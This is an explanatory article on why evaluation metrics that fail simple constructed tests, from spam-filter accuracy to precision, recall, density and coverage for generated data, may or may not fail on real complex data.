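# When an evaluation metric fails simple tests: what follows for complex data

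## What does it mean for a metric to fail a simple case?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns data, or a model's outputs, into a score. The score is meant to stand for the metric's target property, which is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as how well a filter detects spam or how realistic a batch of computer-generated faces is. An easy way to check whether the score follows the target property is to compute it on an input so simple that everyone already knows the right answer. If the score is wrong there, people have to decide what this implies for inputs whose right answer nobody knows.

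The gap between score and property is easy to overlook, because one word often covers both. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is about, the task the model performs, and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the reference. A high share of exact matches is good evidence of reasoning only if the task reflects the phenomenon and the metric reflects performance on the task. Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers presented any evidence of this.

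### A filter that never flags anything

A spam filter receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them spam, and flags nothing. Its accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly, is 99%, because it lets through all 9,900 legitimate messages. But a measure of spam detection should give this filter the lowest possible score, because it detects no spam.

The arithmetic is short. Write *p* for the share of spam in the mail. Then

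accuracy = *p* × (share of spam caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of legitimate mail left alone).

At *p* = 0.01 the first term is at most 0.01, so nearly all of the score depends on how the filter treats messages that are not spam. A filter that went from catching no spam to catching all of it would gain one percentage point, and it would lose that point by wrongly flagging about 1% of the legitimate mail.

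Now compare a second filter, which catches 80 of the 100 spam messages and wrongly flags 120 legitimate ones.

| | Flags nothing | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught, of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Legitimate messages flagged, of 9,900 | 0 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy at the same error rates if half the mail were spam | 50.0% | 89.4% |

Whether accuracy ranks these two filters the wrong way round depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *"In vivo" spam filtering* calls judging a spam filter by accuracy "unrealistic and misleading" in a discussion of errors that do unequal harm, since losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than receiving a piece of spam. On that view, the second filter may be worse than no filter. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* compares the two by dividing the time a user would spend deleting all the spam by hand by the time the user spends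 with the filter on, deleting what gets through and recovering what the filter wrongly blocked. A ratio below 1 means the user is better off without the filter. The second filter gets 100 / (20 + 120), or about 0.71, even if recovering a message takes no longer than deleting one. If flagged mail goes to a folder that someone skims now and then, false alarms do much less harm and the user is better off with the filter.

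Comparing the two filters is a poor test of accuracy as a metric, because the right ranking depends on what the user wants. A good test is to score the filter that flags nothing on its own, because everyone agrees that it detects no spam.

The spam example shows only that accuracy fails as a measure of spam detection when spam is rare. The filter does sort 99% of messages correctly, so accuracy works for anyone who wants to measure the share of messages sorted correctly. The example also doesn't show how well accuracy works when spam is more common. If half the mail were spam, the filter that flags nothing would score 50%, no better than tossing a coin. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) accepts accuracy as appropriate when the classes are balanced, both kinds of error are equally bad and the classifier operates at its best decision threshold.

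A common remedy is to use recall, the share of spam caught, which is 0% for the filter that flags nothing. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which sets out an audit catalogue for machine learning, suggests recall or the miss rate for a medical version of the same example. But recall also fails a simple case, because a filter that flags every message has a recall of 100%.

### Valid and reliable

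A metric is valid when its score depends on the target property and not on something else. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defined validity causally in *The concept of validity* (2004). They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Whether a metric meets this definition depends on how strong the causal link has to be. When 1% of messages are spam, better detection raises accuracy by up to one percentage point. If any influence at all is enough, accuracy is a valid measure of spam detection even in this case.

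Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, rejects that reading as too weak, since it would also admit measurements of very remote effects of the attribute. The opposite reading, that the score must respond to all variation in the attribute and to nothing else, is too strict. Even the best intelligence test would fail it, because motivation and mood also affect the results. Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity is relative to the population and to the purpose of the measurement. A mercury thermometer, for example, measures temperature within a certain range, but not below mercury's freezing point. Similarly, accuracy is a fair measure of spam detection when half the mail is spam, but a very poor one when only 1% is.

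Larroulet Philippi also separates validity from validation. Validity concerns whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure, and validation concerns whether anyone is justified in believing that it does. Testing a metric on simple cases is part of validation. A metric may be valid even if nobody has tested it, and long use does not guarantee validity.

In psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, "reliable" means consistent. *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, covers whether results stay the same over time and across versions of an evaluation, and notes that a measure can be reliable in this sense without being valid. Accuracy is an example, since computing it twice on the same mail gives 99% both times. In the ordinary sense, a metric is reliable if people can trust its scores on the data at hand, so it may be reliable on one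 data set and not on the next. The ordinary sense matters more when moving from simple to complex data.

### Why anyone tests on simple cases

A simple case is a constructed input with few components, for which people know the right score or ranking in advance. A sanity check is a simple case together with a stated criterion for passing. Without the criterion, people can easily explain away a slightly odd score.

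Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) built two such checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for metrics that score short text descriptions, such as "dogs", of what a unit in a neural network responds to. In one, they took the concept that best fits each unit, with labels marking whether it is present in each input, and randomly deleted half of the positive labels. The altered concept covers too little, so its score should fall. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. When the metric was accuracy, the score dropped that much for about 24% of real units.

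The reason is the same as in the spam example. Suppose a unit responds to one input in a thousand and the labels fit it perfectly. Deleting half of the positive labels lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels on the other 999 inputs are still right. The second check added false positive labels until the concept was twice as large. In simulations, accuracy passed this check for units that respond to more than 10% of inputs, and the drop in accuracy shrank towards zero as units responded to fewer inputs. A user who knows how often the units respond can therefore tell roughly where accuracy is safe to use.

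With real data, a wrong score usually looks like any other score. An accuracy of 97% may seem fine if a paper does not mention how rare the positive class is. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that with one positive for every hundred negatives, a classifier that always answers "negative" reaches 99%. It also reports several published methods that are less accurate than the trivial classifier, apparently without anyone noticing.

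A reader of those papers could redo the comparison because the labels exist, but generated data often allows no such check. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) examines metrics for fidelity, which is how realistic the generated samples are, and for diversity, which is how much of the real distribution they cover. Nobody has an independent figure for how much of the variety in human faces a generator covers, so a diversity score of 0.7 could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

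Artificial data remove this difficulty. If the "real" points lie on one shape and the "generated" points on another that does not touch it, no generated point is realistic, and fidelity should be close to 0. Räisä and colleagues say they work this way because each check can isolate a single property, and because in extreme set-ups they know what value a metric should have, which would be much harder to know with real data.

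### From simple settings to complex ones

Toy distributions lack most of the complications of real data, so a critic can fairly ask why failures on them should matter to anyone who works with patient records or photographs. Räisä and colleagues address this objection themselves, replying that a metric "that does not work even in many simple settings" is "unlikely to work in more complex settings".

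The word "many" matters in that claim, because a single failure would support much less. Räisä and colleagues put each metric through a series of checks, and every metric failed a large number of them. They say explicitly that a metric need not pass them all to be useful. For example, accuracy gives a high score to a filter that flags nothing when spam is rare, but someone who only ever handles mail with about equal amounts of spam and legitimate messages can ignore this failure.

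"Unlikely" makes this a claim about probability, so a metric could fail many simple checks and still work on a particular real data set, though such a metric should be uncommon. Räisä and colleagues don't put a number on "unlikely", and they support the claim by argument rather than measurement, since all of their checks use artificial data. The failed checks are enough to show that the metrics have flaws, but not that those flaws will spoil results on real data, so people can reasonably accept the first conclusion and dispute the second.

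### Goodhart's law is about a different failure

People often confuse this kind of failure with a Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020).

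The spam filter's 99% accuracy was a misleading measure of its detection from the start, even though nobody was trying to raise it. A metric that was never valid can fail this way on the first day of use, and a simple case can expose the problem before then.

School tests can also fail because someone interferes with them. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, test scores follow what pupils have learned until a teacher alters the scores. The altered scores no longer measure learning, but a check on the tests before the teacher interfered would have found no fault. Manheim similarly separates two "distinct but interrelated" problems in building metrics. Designers have to bring the metric closer to the true goal and keep people from gaming whatever difference remains.

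The first failure can lead to the second because an optimiser can exploit that difference. Suppose a team has the second filter from the table, flagged mail goes to a folder that someone skims, and a manager asks for higher accuracy. The team can try to build a better detector, which is hard, or raise the threshold until the filter flags nothing, which takes a minute. Raising the threshold lifts accuracy from 98.6% to 99%, but the share of spam caught falls from 80% to zero. A filter is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if it catches more spam messages than it wrongly flags legitimate ones. A team that cannot build such a filter gets its best score by flagging nothing.

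The metric was flawed before anyone optimised for it, but at that stage the flaw only gave the team a misleading number. Optimising for the metric then left the team without a working detector. Even a much smaller flaw can matter if the selection is strong enough. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that any inexact metric diverges from its goal among the highest scores, because selecting for a high score also selects for the error in it.

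## What happened when metrics for generated data were given simple tests?

A generative model learns from real data and produces new data of the same kind, such as photographs of faces or rows for a table of patient records. Its samples can lack fidelity, meaning they look unrealistic, or diversity, meaning they are too similar to each other. The most popular score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), combines the two faults in a single number.

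In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues compared several set-ups of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. FID rated two of them as almost equally good, although one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied images that were nearly all broken. They proposed separate scores for fidelity and diversity instead, and most later metrics for these two qualities build on that pair.

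### How the metrics work

The metrics first turn each sample into a point in a space with many dimensions. For images, a neural network trained to classify pictures does this, placing similar images close together. For tables, it is enough to rescale the numerical columns and give each category its own column of zeros and ones. The distance between two points then represents how different the samples are.

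Nobody knows exactly which region of this space the real data occupy, so the metrics approximate it with the union of nearest-neighbour balls. Each ball is centred on a real point and extends just far enough to reach that point's *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real points. The balls are therefore small where real points are dense and large where they are sparse. The metrics approximate the region that the generator can reach in the same way, using balls around the generated points.

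With *N* real and *M* generated points, the two scores are

precision = (number of generated points that lie in at least one real ball) / *M*

recall = (number of real points that lie in at least one generated ball) / *N*.

Precision measures fidelity and recall measures diversity. The names come from classification, but recall has a different meaning here. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used *k* = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated points. A larger *k* covers more of the true region but also more of the space outside it.

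Researchers still use these definitions. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies them to generated gene-expression profiles. It treats high precision as a sign that the profiles are realistic and high recall as a sign that they cover the full diversity of the real data.

### Early failures and the first repair

The simplest test of precision and recall uses a perfect generator, whose samples come from the same distribution as the real data, so both scores should be close to 1. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, using a standard normal distribution in 64 dimensions, where each point is 64 independent draws from a bell curve. Precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67. Taken at face value, that precision would mean about a third of the samples were unrealistic, even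 though they came from the same distribution as the real data.

If the real and generated points come from the same distribution, a generated point lies in *k* of the *N* balls on average, whatever the number of dimensions. When the other *N* − 1 real points and one generated point are ranked by their distance from a given real point, the generated point is equally likely to hold any of the *N* ranks. Its chance of being among the *k* nearest, and therefore inside that real point's ball, is *k*/*N*. A precision of 0.68 therefore means that the generated points are spread very unevenly among the balls, with some in many balls and about a third in none. This fits a known feature of high-dimensional data, which is that some points, called "hubs", are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others.

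A generator can also get perfect precision and recall while producing only two distinct points. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses the two training points that are furthest apart as a generator's whole output. Both are real, so precision is 1. With *k* = 1, the ball around each point reaches exactly to the other. No training point is further away than that, so each ball contains the entire training set. If the training set is large, recall on new real data is then very likely to be 1 too. With *k* = 3, two copies of each point have the same effect.

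Isolated points get huge balls, and Naeem and colleagues found that one such point is enough to distort the scores. They moved the generated distribution steadily away from the real one, which should lower precision. With a single outlier among the real data, precision started to rise again once the shift was large enough, because the generated points were entering the outlier's ball.

Their repair consists of two new metrics:

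density = (total number of real balls containing each generated point, summed over all generated points) / (*k* × *M*)

coverage = (number of real points whose own ball contains at least one generated point) / *N*.

Under density, a generated point that lies only in an outlier's ball scores 1/*k* instead of 1. Coverage uses balls around real points because generated data tend to contain more outliers than real data.

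Both metrics also do well with a perfect generator. A generated point then lies in *k* real balls on average, so the expected density is exactly 1. With equal numbers of real and generated points, each near neighbour of a real point is about as likely to be generated as real. A real point's ball contains no generated point if its *k* nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2^*k*. For *k* = 5, this gives an expected coverage of about 0.97. In the 64-dimensional test, density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97.

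Naeem and colleagues also tested whether the metrics detect a loss of variety. They started with ten clusters and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall barely changed until that cluster held about 90% of the samples. Large balls were again the cause. The few generated points left in a thinned-out cluster have distant neighbours, so their balls are large enough to still cover the real points there. Coverage fell gradually, as it should.

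Density has a flaw of its own, however, because a single point can score more than 1. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with three generated points and *k* = 2. Two of the points lie in three real balls each and the third, a bad sample, lies in none. This can happen with only three real points, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With *k* = 2, each ball reaches the other two corners, so a point near the centre is in all three balls. The scores are 3/2, 3/2 and 0, and

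density = (3/2 + 3/2 + 0) / 3 = 1.

This is the score of a perfect generator, although a third of the output is bad. The older precision metric correctly gives 2/3, and so does the version that Salvy and colleagues propose, which caps each point's score at 1.

### Six pairs of metrics and fourteen settings

By 2023 there were several more repairs, and each of the papers proposing them looked at only a small number of problems. Räisä and colleagues wanted to know whether a metric that fixes one problem still has the problems reported in other papers, or has acquired new ones. They began with six desiderata for any metric of generated data:

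- Purpose: the metric measures something of direct practical interest, gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or correlates with a better measure that is impractical to compute. Fidelity and diversity metrics are of the interpretable kind.
- Hyperparameters: the user has few settings to choose, and their effects are clear.
- Data: the metric needs less real data than the problem offers. The tests set the limit at 1,000 points.
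- Bounds: the lowest and highest possible scores are clear, so that a score means something without a comparison.
- Invariance: the score stays the same under changes that don't affect quality, such as a change of units.
- Computation: the metric runs in a reasonable time.

Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of metrics, each with one metric for fidelity and one for diversity. Two are the pairs described above, which they call improved precision and recall, and density and coverage. Integrated α-precision and β-recall use a neural network trained to pack the data into a single ball, and compare how much of each data set lies within smaller balls of various sizes. Precision cover and recall cover count a ball as covered only if it contains several points. Symmetric precision and recall each take the lower of two scores, one from balls around real points and one from balls around generated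 points. Probabilistic precision and recall replace the inside-or-outside test with an estimated probability that falls with distance.

The tests consist of 14 settings, most of them from earlier papers. They provide 14 checks of purpose, which test whether a metric broadly does what it is for. The two counts match because one setting, in which clusters disappear from the generated data, has two versions that count as separate checks, while another, which changes the scale of one dimension, tests only invariance and bounds.

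Code determines whether a metric passes, using scores averaged over ten repeats. In the simplest setting, the real data follow a standard normal distribution, and the generated data follow the same distribution with its mean shifted from far on one side to far on the other. A good metric's score should rise until the two distributions coincide and then fall. To pass the check of purpose, a metric must score at least 0.2 higher at the midpoint than at either end, the midpoint must be within 0.1 of the highest score, and both ends must be within 0.1 of the lowest. The check of bounds is stricter and requires scores within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 in the middle. If a setting has several variations, here 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, the metric must pass in all of them.

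Some settings have more than one defensible answer. Suppose the generated distribution is centred on the real one but much wider. It covers all the real data, which suggests high diversity, but its samples rarely land where real points are dense, which suggests low diversity. Räisä and colleagues accept either answer from a diversity metric, provided the metric is consistent across the variations of a check.

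### Which metrics passed

The table lists the 14 checks of purpose with the number of metrics that passed each one.

| Real and generated data | Fidelity metrics passing, of 6 | Diversity metrics passing, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions with different means | 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus an identical heavy-tailed variable | 6 | 6 |
| Two normal distributions with different means, plus one outlier | 4 | 5 |
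| Two normal distributions with different widths | 3 | 3 |
| Two real clusters, one wide generated cluster over both | 6 | 0 |
| Five real clusters, one to ten generated clusters | 3 | 2 |
| Ten real clusters, up to nine of them dropped one at a time | 3 | 4 |
| Ten real clusters, nine of them thinned out together | 2 | 3 |
| A ball and a ring around it that does not touch it | 5 | 1 |
| Surfaces of two spheres with the same centre | 2 | 1 |
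| Two overlapping cubes, with both data sets growing | 0 | 0 |
| Two overlapping cubes, with only the generated data growing | 0 | 0 |
| A large difference in one dimension, none in the others | 0 | 0 |
| A continuous variable and the same variable rounded | 0 | 0 |

All twelve metrics can detect a simple shift in the mean, even when the data also include a heavy-tailed variable. Every metric fails both cube checks, the check with a difference in one dimension, and the check with rounded values. All the diversity metrics also fail when one wide generated cluster replaces two real ones.

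The next table counts passes by metric. In each cell the fidelity metric comes first and the diversity metric second.

| Pair of metrics | Checks of purpose passed, of 14 | Checks of bounds passed, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision, recall | 8, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Density, coverage | 8, 5 | 8, 7 |
| Integrated α-precision, β-recall | 6, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Precision cover, recall cover | 4, 4 | 5, 8 |
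| Symmetric precision, recall | 5, 5 | 4, 3 |
| Probabilistic precision, recall | 9, 7 | 2, 2 |

In the checks of purpose, the fidelity metrics pass between 4 and 9 and the diversity metrics between 4 and 7. Small differences in these counts mean little. When Salvy and colleagues reran the code, seven of the 360 results for these metrics (30 checks of all kinds for each of 12 metrics) changed because the random seeds differ from one session to the next. They also dispute some of the pass criteria. The counts treat all failures alike, whether a metric is wrong throughout or only at one extreme of a setting.

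The probabilistic pair does best on the checks of purpose and worst on the checks of bounds. Its scores often move in the right direction but don't reach 0 or 1 when they should, so they are more useful for comparing two generators than for judging one. Density passes more checks of bounds than any other fidelity metric, but in some high-dimensional settings it reaches about 200, although a perfect generator scores about 1. An integrated α-precision of about 0.5 is the best possible score in some of the 64-dimensional settings but a bad one in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

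Every metric also fails the check on the amount of data, which requires scores to settle by 1,000 data points. Many still change at around 10,000. Two teams that clean the same table differently and end up with different numbers of rows could therefore get different scores for equally good generators.

The choice of metric depends on which faults matter. Räisä and colleagues recommend improved precision and probabilistic precision and recall for detecting lost, merged or invented clusters. They advise against improved precision, improved recall and symmetric precision when outliers are a concern. They recommend no metric for finding a difference in one dimension among many.

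### Why every metric fails some checks

Räisä and colleagues attribute many of the hardest failures to Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which all twelve metrics rely on in some way. This distance can hide an obvious difference.

One check simulates a generator that gets one column of a table badly wrong and every other column right. The first column of the real data follows a standard normal distribution, and the first generated column follows the same distribution shifted by 6. A threshold at 3 on this column alone would tell real rows from generated ones about 99.9% of the time. Between 1 and 1,000 other columns have the same distribution in both data sets. The correct score is close to 0 regardless of the number of other columns, because hardly any generated row could have come from the real distribution.

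The squared Euclidean distance between two rows is the sum of the squared differences in each column. For two independent standard normal points, the difference in one column has a variance of 2, so its square averages 2 and has a variance of 8. Over 64 columns, the squared distance averages 128, with a standard deviation of √512, or about 23. A gap of 5 in one column adds only 25 to the average, little more than the usual variation between pairs of rows. The gap of 6 in the check adds 36.

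With 1,000 columns the problem is much worse. The squared distance averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 89, and a gap of 6 adds only 36, so the typical distance grows by less than 1%. A generated row with an impossible value in its first column is about as far from the real rows as they are from each other, so it lands in their balls almost as often as a real row would.

Integrated α-precision and β-recall come closest to passing. Their scores are near 0 with 1 extra column and with 1,000, but vary too much in between. Räisä and colleagues suspect they partly succeed because the neural network can learn a representation in which the one wrong column stands out.

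The cube checks involve a similar effect. Real and generated points fill two cubes with sides of length 1, shifted so that a fifth of their volume overlaps. Four fifths of the generated points lie outside the real cube, so fidelity should be 0.2. In one dimension, this takes a shift of 0.8. In 64 dimensions, the cubes have to overlap by 0.2^(1/64), or about 0.975, along each side, so the shift per side is only 0.025. The total straight-line shift is about 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart. The distances between real and generated points are therefore nearly the same as if the cubes coincided, and none of the metrics comes close to 0.2.

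Rounding is different because the failure depends on scale. Suppose the real data are whole numbers and the generated data are not. If the values mostly lie between −3 and 3, many of the 1,000 real points coincide, so their nearest neighbours are at distance zero and their balls shrink to single points. Generated values such as 1.37 fall outside, as they should. If the values run into the thousands, neighbouring real points are usually a few units apart, and their balls contain the fractional values in between. This fits the results, since most failures occur only when the rounding is very fine compared with the spread of the data. The failure is therefore less of a concern for ages in years than for incomes in whole pounds.

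### Spheres inside spheres

The two-sphere check comes from *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023). Real points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and generated points lie on the surface of a sphere with the same centre and radius *r*. The surfaces never touch unless *r* is 1, so every metric should give a low score when *r* is clearly below or above 1. Precision and recall both do this in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, but in high dimensions each gives a low score on only one side of 1.

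On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, lines from the centre to two random points almost always meet at nearly a right angle, so by Pythagoras the points are about √2 apart. Even a point's nearest neighbours are not much closer unless the number of samples is enormous. The ball around each real point therefore has a radius of about √2 and reaches well past the centre of the sphere.

A generated point at distance *r* from the centre is also at nearly a right angle to almost every real point, so its distance from them is about √(1 + *r*²). It lies inside their balls if 1 + *r*² is less than 2, which is true when *r* is less than 1. Precision is therefore close to 1 for any generated sphere inside the real one, and close to 0 for any sphere outside it. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove a version of this for the limit of many dimensions, provided the number of samples does not grow exponentially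 with the number of dimensions. As a result, samples far inside the real sphere get a much higher fidelity score than samples just outside it.

Recall errs in the opposite direction because it uses balls around the generated points. These balls have a radius of about *r*√2, so they contain the real points when 1 + *r*² < 2*r*², or *r* > 1. Coverage also measures diversity, but it uses balls around the real points, so it errs in the same direction as precision. Density can reach 200 for the same reason. With 1,000 real points and *k* = 5, a generated point near the centre lies in all 1,000 balls and scores 1,000/5 = 200.

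Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed use these opposite errors to build their symmetric metrics. For each property, they compute one score with balls around the real points and another with balls around the generated points, and keep the lower score. On either side of the real sphere, one score is close to 0. Symmetric precision and symmetric recall are the only pair in which both metrics pass the check of purpose with the spheres.

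But symmetric precision then fails the test for dropped clusters, which ordinary precision passes. Suppose the real data have ten equal clusters of 100 points, and all 1,000 generated points lie in one of them. Every generated point is realistic, so fidelity should stay close to 1. The second score is the share of generated points whose surrounding ball contains a real point. In the shared cluster, generated points outnumber real ones by ten to one, so the chance that a generated point's five nearest neighbours are all generated is about (10/11)^5, or 0.62. About 62% of the balls therefore contain no real point, and symmetric precision drops to 0.38 or less.

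No fidelity metric passes both the check with spheres and the check with two normal distributions of different widths. In 64 dimensions, nearly all points from a standard normal distribution lie close to a sphere of radius 8, and those from a distribution a third as wide lie close to a sphere of radius 2.7. This arrangement is almost the same as one sphere inside another, so a metric that uses only the distances between sampled points has very little information to distinguish the two cases. But Räisä and colleagues want high fidelity for the narrow distribution, because it sits where the real distribution has its highest density, and low fidelity for the inner sphere, because real points never occur there. Improved precision, density and probabilistic precision pass the check with normal distributions and fail the one with spheres. Integrated α-precision and symmetric precision do the reverse,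 and precision cover fails both.

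## Why should a failure on a simple case be expected to recur on real data?

All twelve metrics for fidelity and diversity give wrong scores on some artificial data. A hospital that wants to judge a synthetic copy of its patient records has to decide whether to expect wrong scores there too. A failure on a simple case proves that a metric does not work everywhere, but it doesn't show whether the metric will fail on the hospital's records. The failure is more worrying if the records contain the same difficulty, if a permanent feature of the metric caused it, or if reliable metrics seldom fail simple cases. These are three separate arguments with different weaknesses.

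### What one counterexample proves

If a metric gives a wrong score on any dataset, however artificial, then the claim that it works on all data is false. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (Amad, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses such counterexamples against standard metrics for synthetic medical data. Researchers use medical data to estimate how well a treatment works for different patients. A synthetic copy is good enough for this only if it preserves the patients' characteristics, how doctors assign the treatment, and how the outcome depends on both.

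Amad and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, each with one characteristic drawn from a standard normal distribution, a treatment assigned by coin toss, and an outcome with random noise. They then made three copies, each with one part ruined. In one, every patient's characteristic is 0. In another, nobody receives the treatment. For the third, they started from an original in which the treatment raises the outcome by the square of the patient's characteristic, and removed that effect. They consider all three copies useless for estimating treatment effects.

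| Ruined part | Inverse KL divergence | Integrated α-precision | Integrated β-recall | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' characteristic | 0.681 | 0.902 | 0.368 | 0.085 |
| Treatment | 0.685 | 0.501 | 0.333 | 0.074 |
| Effect on the outcome | 0.844 | 0.905 | 0.430 | 0.008 |

All four scores run from 0 to 1. Higher is better, except for the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures a distance between the two distributions and should be close to 0.

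The copy without a treatment effect is the most striking. In the original, the treatment raises the outcome by 1 on average, because the square of a standard normal variable averages 1. In the copy, the treatment has no effect, yet integrated α-precision is above 0.9 and the maximum mean discrepancy is almost ideal. Both scores are good because few rows have changed much. Half of the patients never had the treatment, so their rows are unaffected. For about two thirds of the others, the missing effect is smaller than the standard deviation of the noise.

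The metrics do detect some of the damage, since integrated α-precision drops to 0.501 when nobody receives the treatment. The other scores are hard to interpret because Amad and colleagues report no scores for an undamaged copy. In a related simulation with ten characteristics, even the copy that led to the most accurate treatment effects had a β-recall of only 0.584, so 0.430 may be less bad than it looks. A high fidelity score is also defensible for a copy in which every patient's characteristic is 0, because an average patient is realistic.

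Even so, the example proves, without any assumptions about probability, that high α-precision does not guarantee that a copy preserves treatment effects. But the "real" patients were also simulated, so a hospital can't infer from them that a particular copy of its own records has lost the treatment effect.

### Real data often contain several difficulties

A table of patient records might have ages in whole years, a few extreme laboratory values, several distinct groups of patients and a hundred columns. Räisä and colleagues test one such difficulty in each check, but they expect a real data set to contain many at once. A single difficulty can make a score meaningless. They also warn that a metric that fails because of one difficulty may then fail on others that it handles well in isolation.

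Each check a metric fails adds to the chance that a real data set will contain a difficulty it handles badly. Density fails six of the 14 checks of purpose. If a real data set has an independent 20% chance of containing each of those six difficulties, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. If each has only a 5% chance, the total is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Both totals are probably too high for these individual chances, because difficulties often occur together and two of the six checks use the same pair of cubes.

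This argument fails if the real data don't contain the difficulty. Räisä and colleagues therefore ask users to justify why a metric's known failures don't matter in their setting. Users can easily check for some difficulties by counting a table's columns or looking for outliers. But others are faults of the generator, such as a lost cluster or one badly wrong column, and users can't rule these out in advance because they are using the metric to find them.

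Errors can also cancel. Density gives a perfect generator in 64 dimensions almost exactly the right score, but only because the points that lie in many balls offset those that lie in none. A generator with a third of its output bad got a perfect density through the same kind of cancellation. Someone who sees a density of 1 on real data cannot tell which of these has happened.

### When the cause is part of the metric

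There is more reason to expect a failure to recur when its cause is known. Räisä and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distance causes the failures in many of the hardest checks, and a metric that uses Euclidean distance on artificial data also uses it on patient records.

If we know why a metric fails a simple test, we can predict how the failure will change with the data without testing the metric on a real table. In the check with one wrong column, the error adds the same amount to the squared distance however many other columns there are. But if the columns are independent, the usual variation in squared distance between pairs of rows grows with the square root of the number of columns. Having four times as many columns therefore makes the error half as large relative to that variation.

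Amad and colleagues identify a similar cause of failure in metrics that compare whole data sets without distinguishing characteristics, treatments and outcomes. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one such metric, measures how far one distribution is from another. If the characteristics are independent, the divergence is a sum with one term for each characteristic, one for the treatment and one for the outcome. Suppose each characteristic contributes 0.01, the treatment contributes almost nothing, and the outcome contributes 0.02 in a good copy and 0.20 in a bad one. With five characteristics, the totals are 0.07 and 0.25. With 1,000 characteristics, they are 10.02 and 10.20, which differ by less than 2%.

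Amad and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two totals approaches 1 as the number of characteristics grows, assuming that the errors on additional characteristics don't shrink toward zero. The difference between the totals stays at 0.18, so an exact calculation would still rank the copies correctly. But people have to estimate the divergence from samples, and estimation error can easily hide a small relative difference.

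Their simulation with ten characteristics suggests that this matters with far fewer than 1,000 columns. They made four copies that differ only in how they model the outcome. The error in the treatment effects estimated from these copies ranged from 0.525 to 1.279, but α-precision only ranged from 0.919 to 0.927. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov score was highest for the worst copy. It compares columns one at a time, so it reveals very little about a treatment effect, which is a relationship between columns.

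The cause of a failure can be present in real data and still do much less harm there. The calculation with one wrong column assumes that the other columns are independent, which is rarely true of real tables. At the opposite extreme, 1,000 columns all contain the same standardised variable. The 1,000 real rows then lie along a line, so close together that a typical nearest-neighbour ball with *k* = 5 has a radius of only about 0.2. If one further column is wrong by 6, almost every generated row falls outside all the balls, and improved precision correctly drops to nearly 0. Real tables lie between these extremes, so the number of columns alone does not determine whether the failure recurs.

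The choice of representation can weaken the cause of a failure too, as the neural network in integrated α-precision and β-recall seems to do. Image metrics also measure distances between a neural network's outputs, so a failure on raw columns of numbers is weaker evidence about photographs than about tables.

### How far a failure should shift the odds

Probability theory offers a way to combine these considerations. Suppose that half of all metrics are reliable on the data at hand. A reliable metric has a 10% chance of failing a certain simple case, and an unreliable one has a 60% chance. Out of 200 metrics, 100 are reliable and 10 of these fail. Another 60 failures come from the 100 unreliable metrics. A metric that fails therefore has a 10 in 70 chance of being reliable:

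P(reliable | failed) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For a failure, this ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which changes even odds to 6 to 1 against the metric. A pass would shift the odds the other way by a smaller factor.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the probability that a metric is reliable given that it has failed, with the failure rate of unreliable metrics fixed at 60%.

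| Chance that a reliable metric fails | Probability before the test: 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
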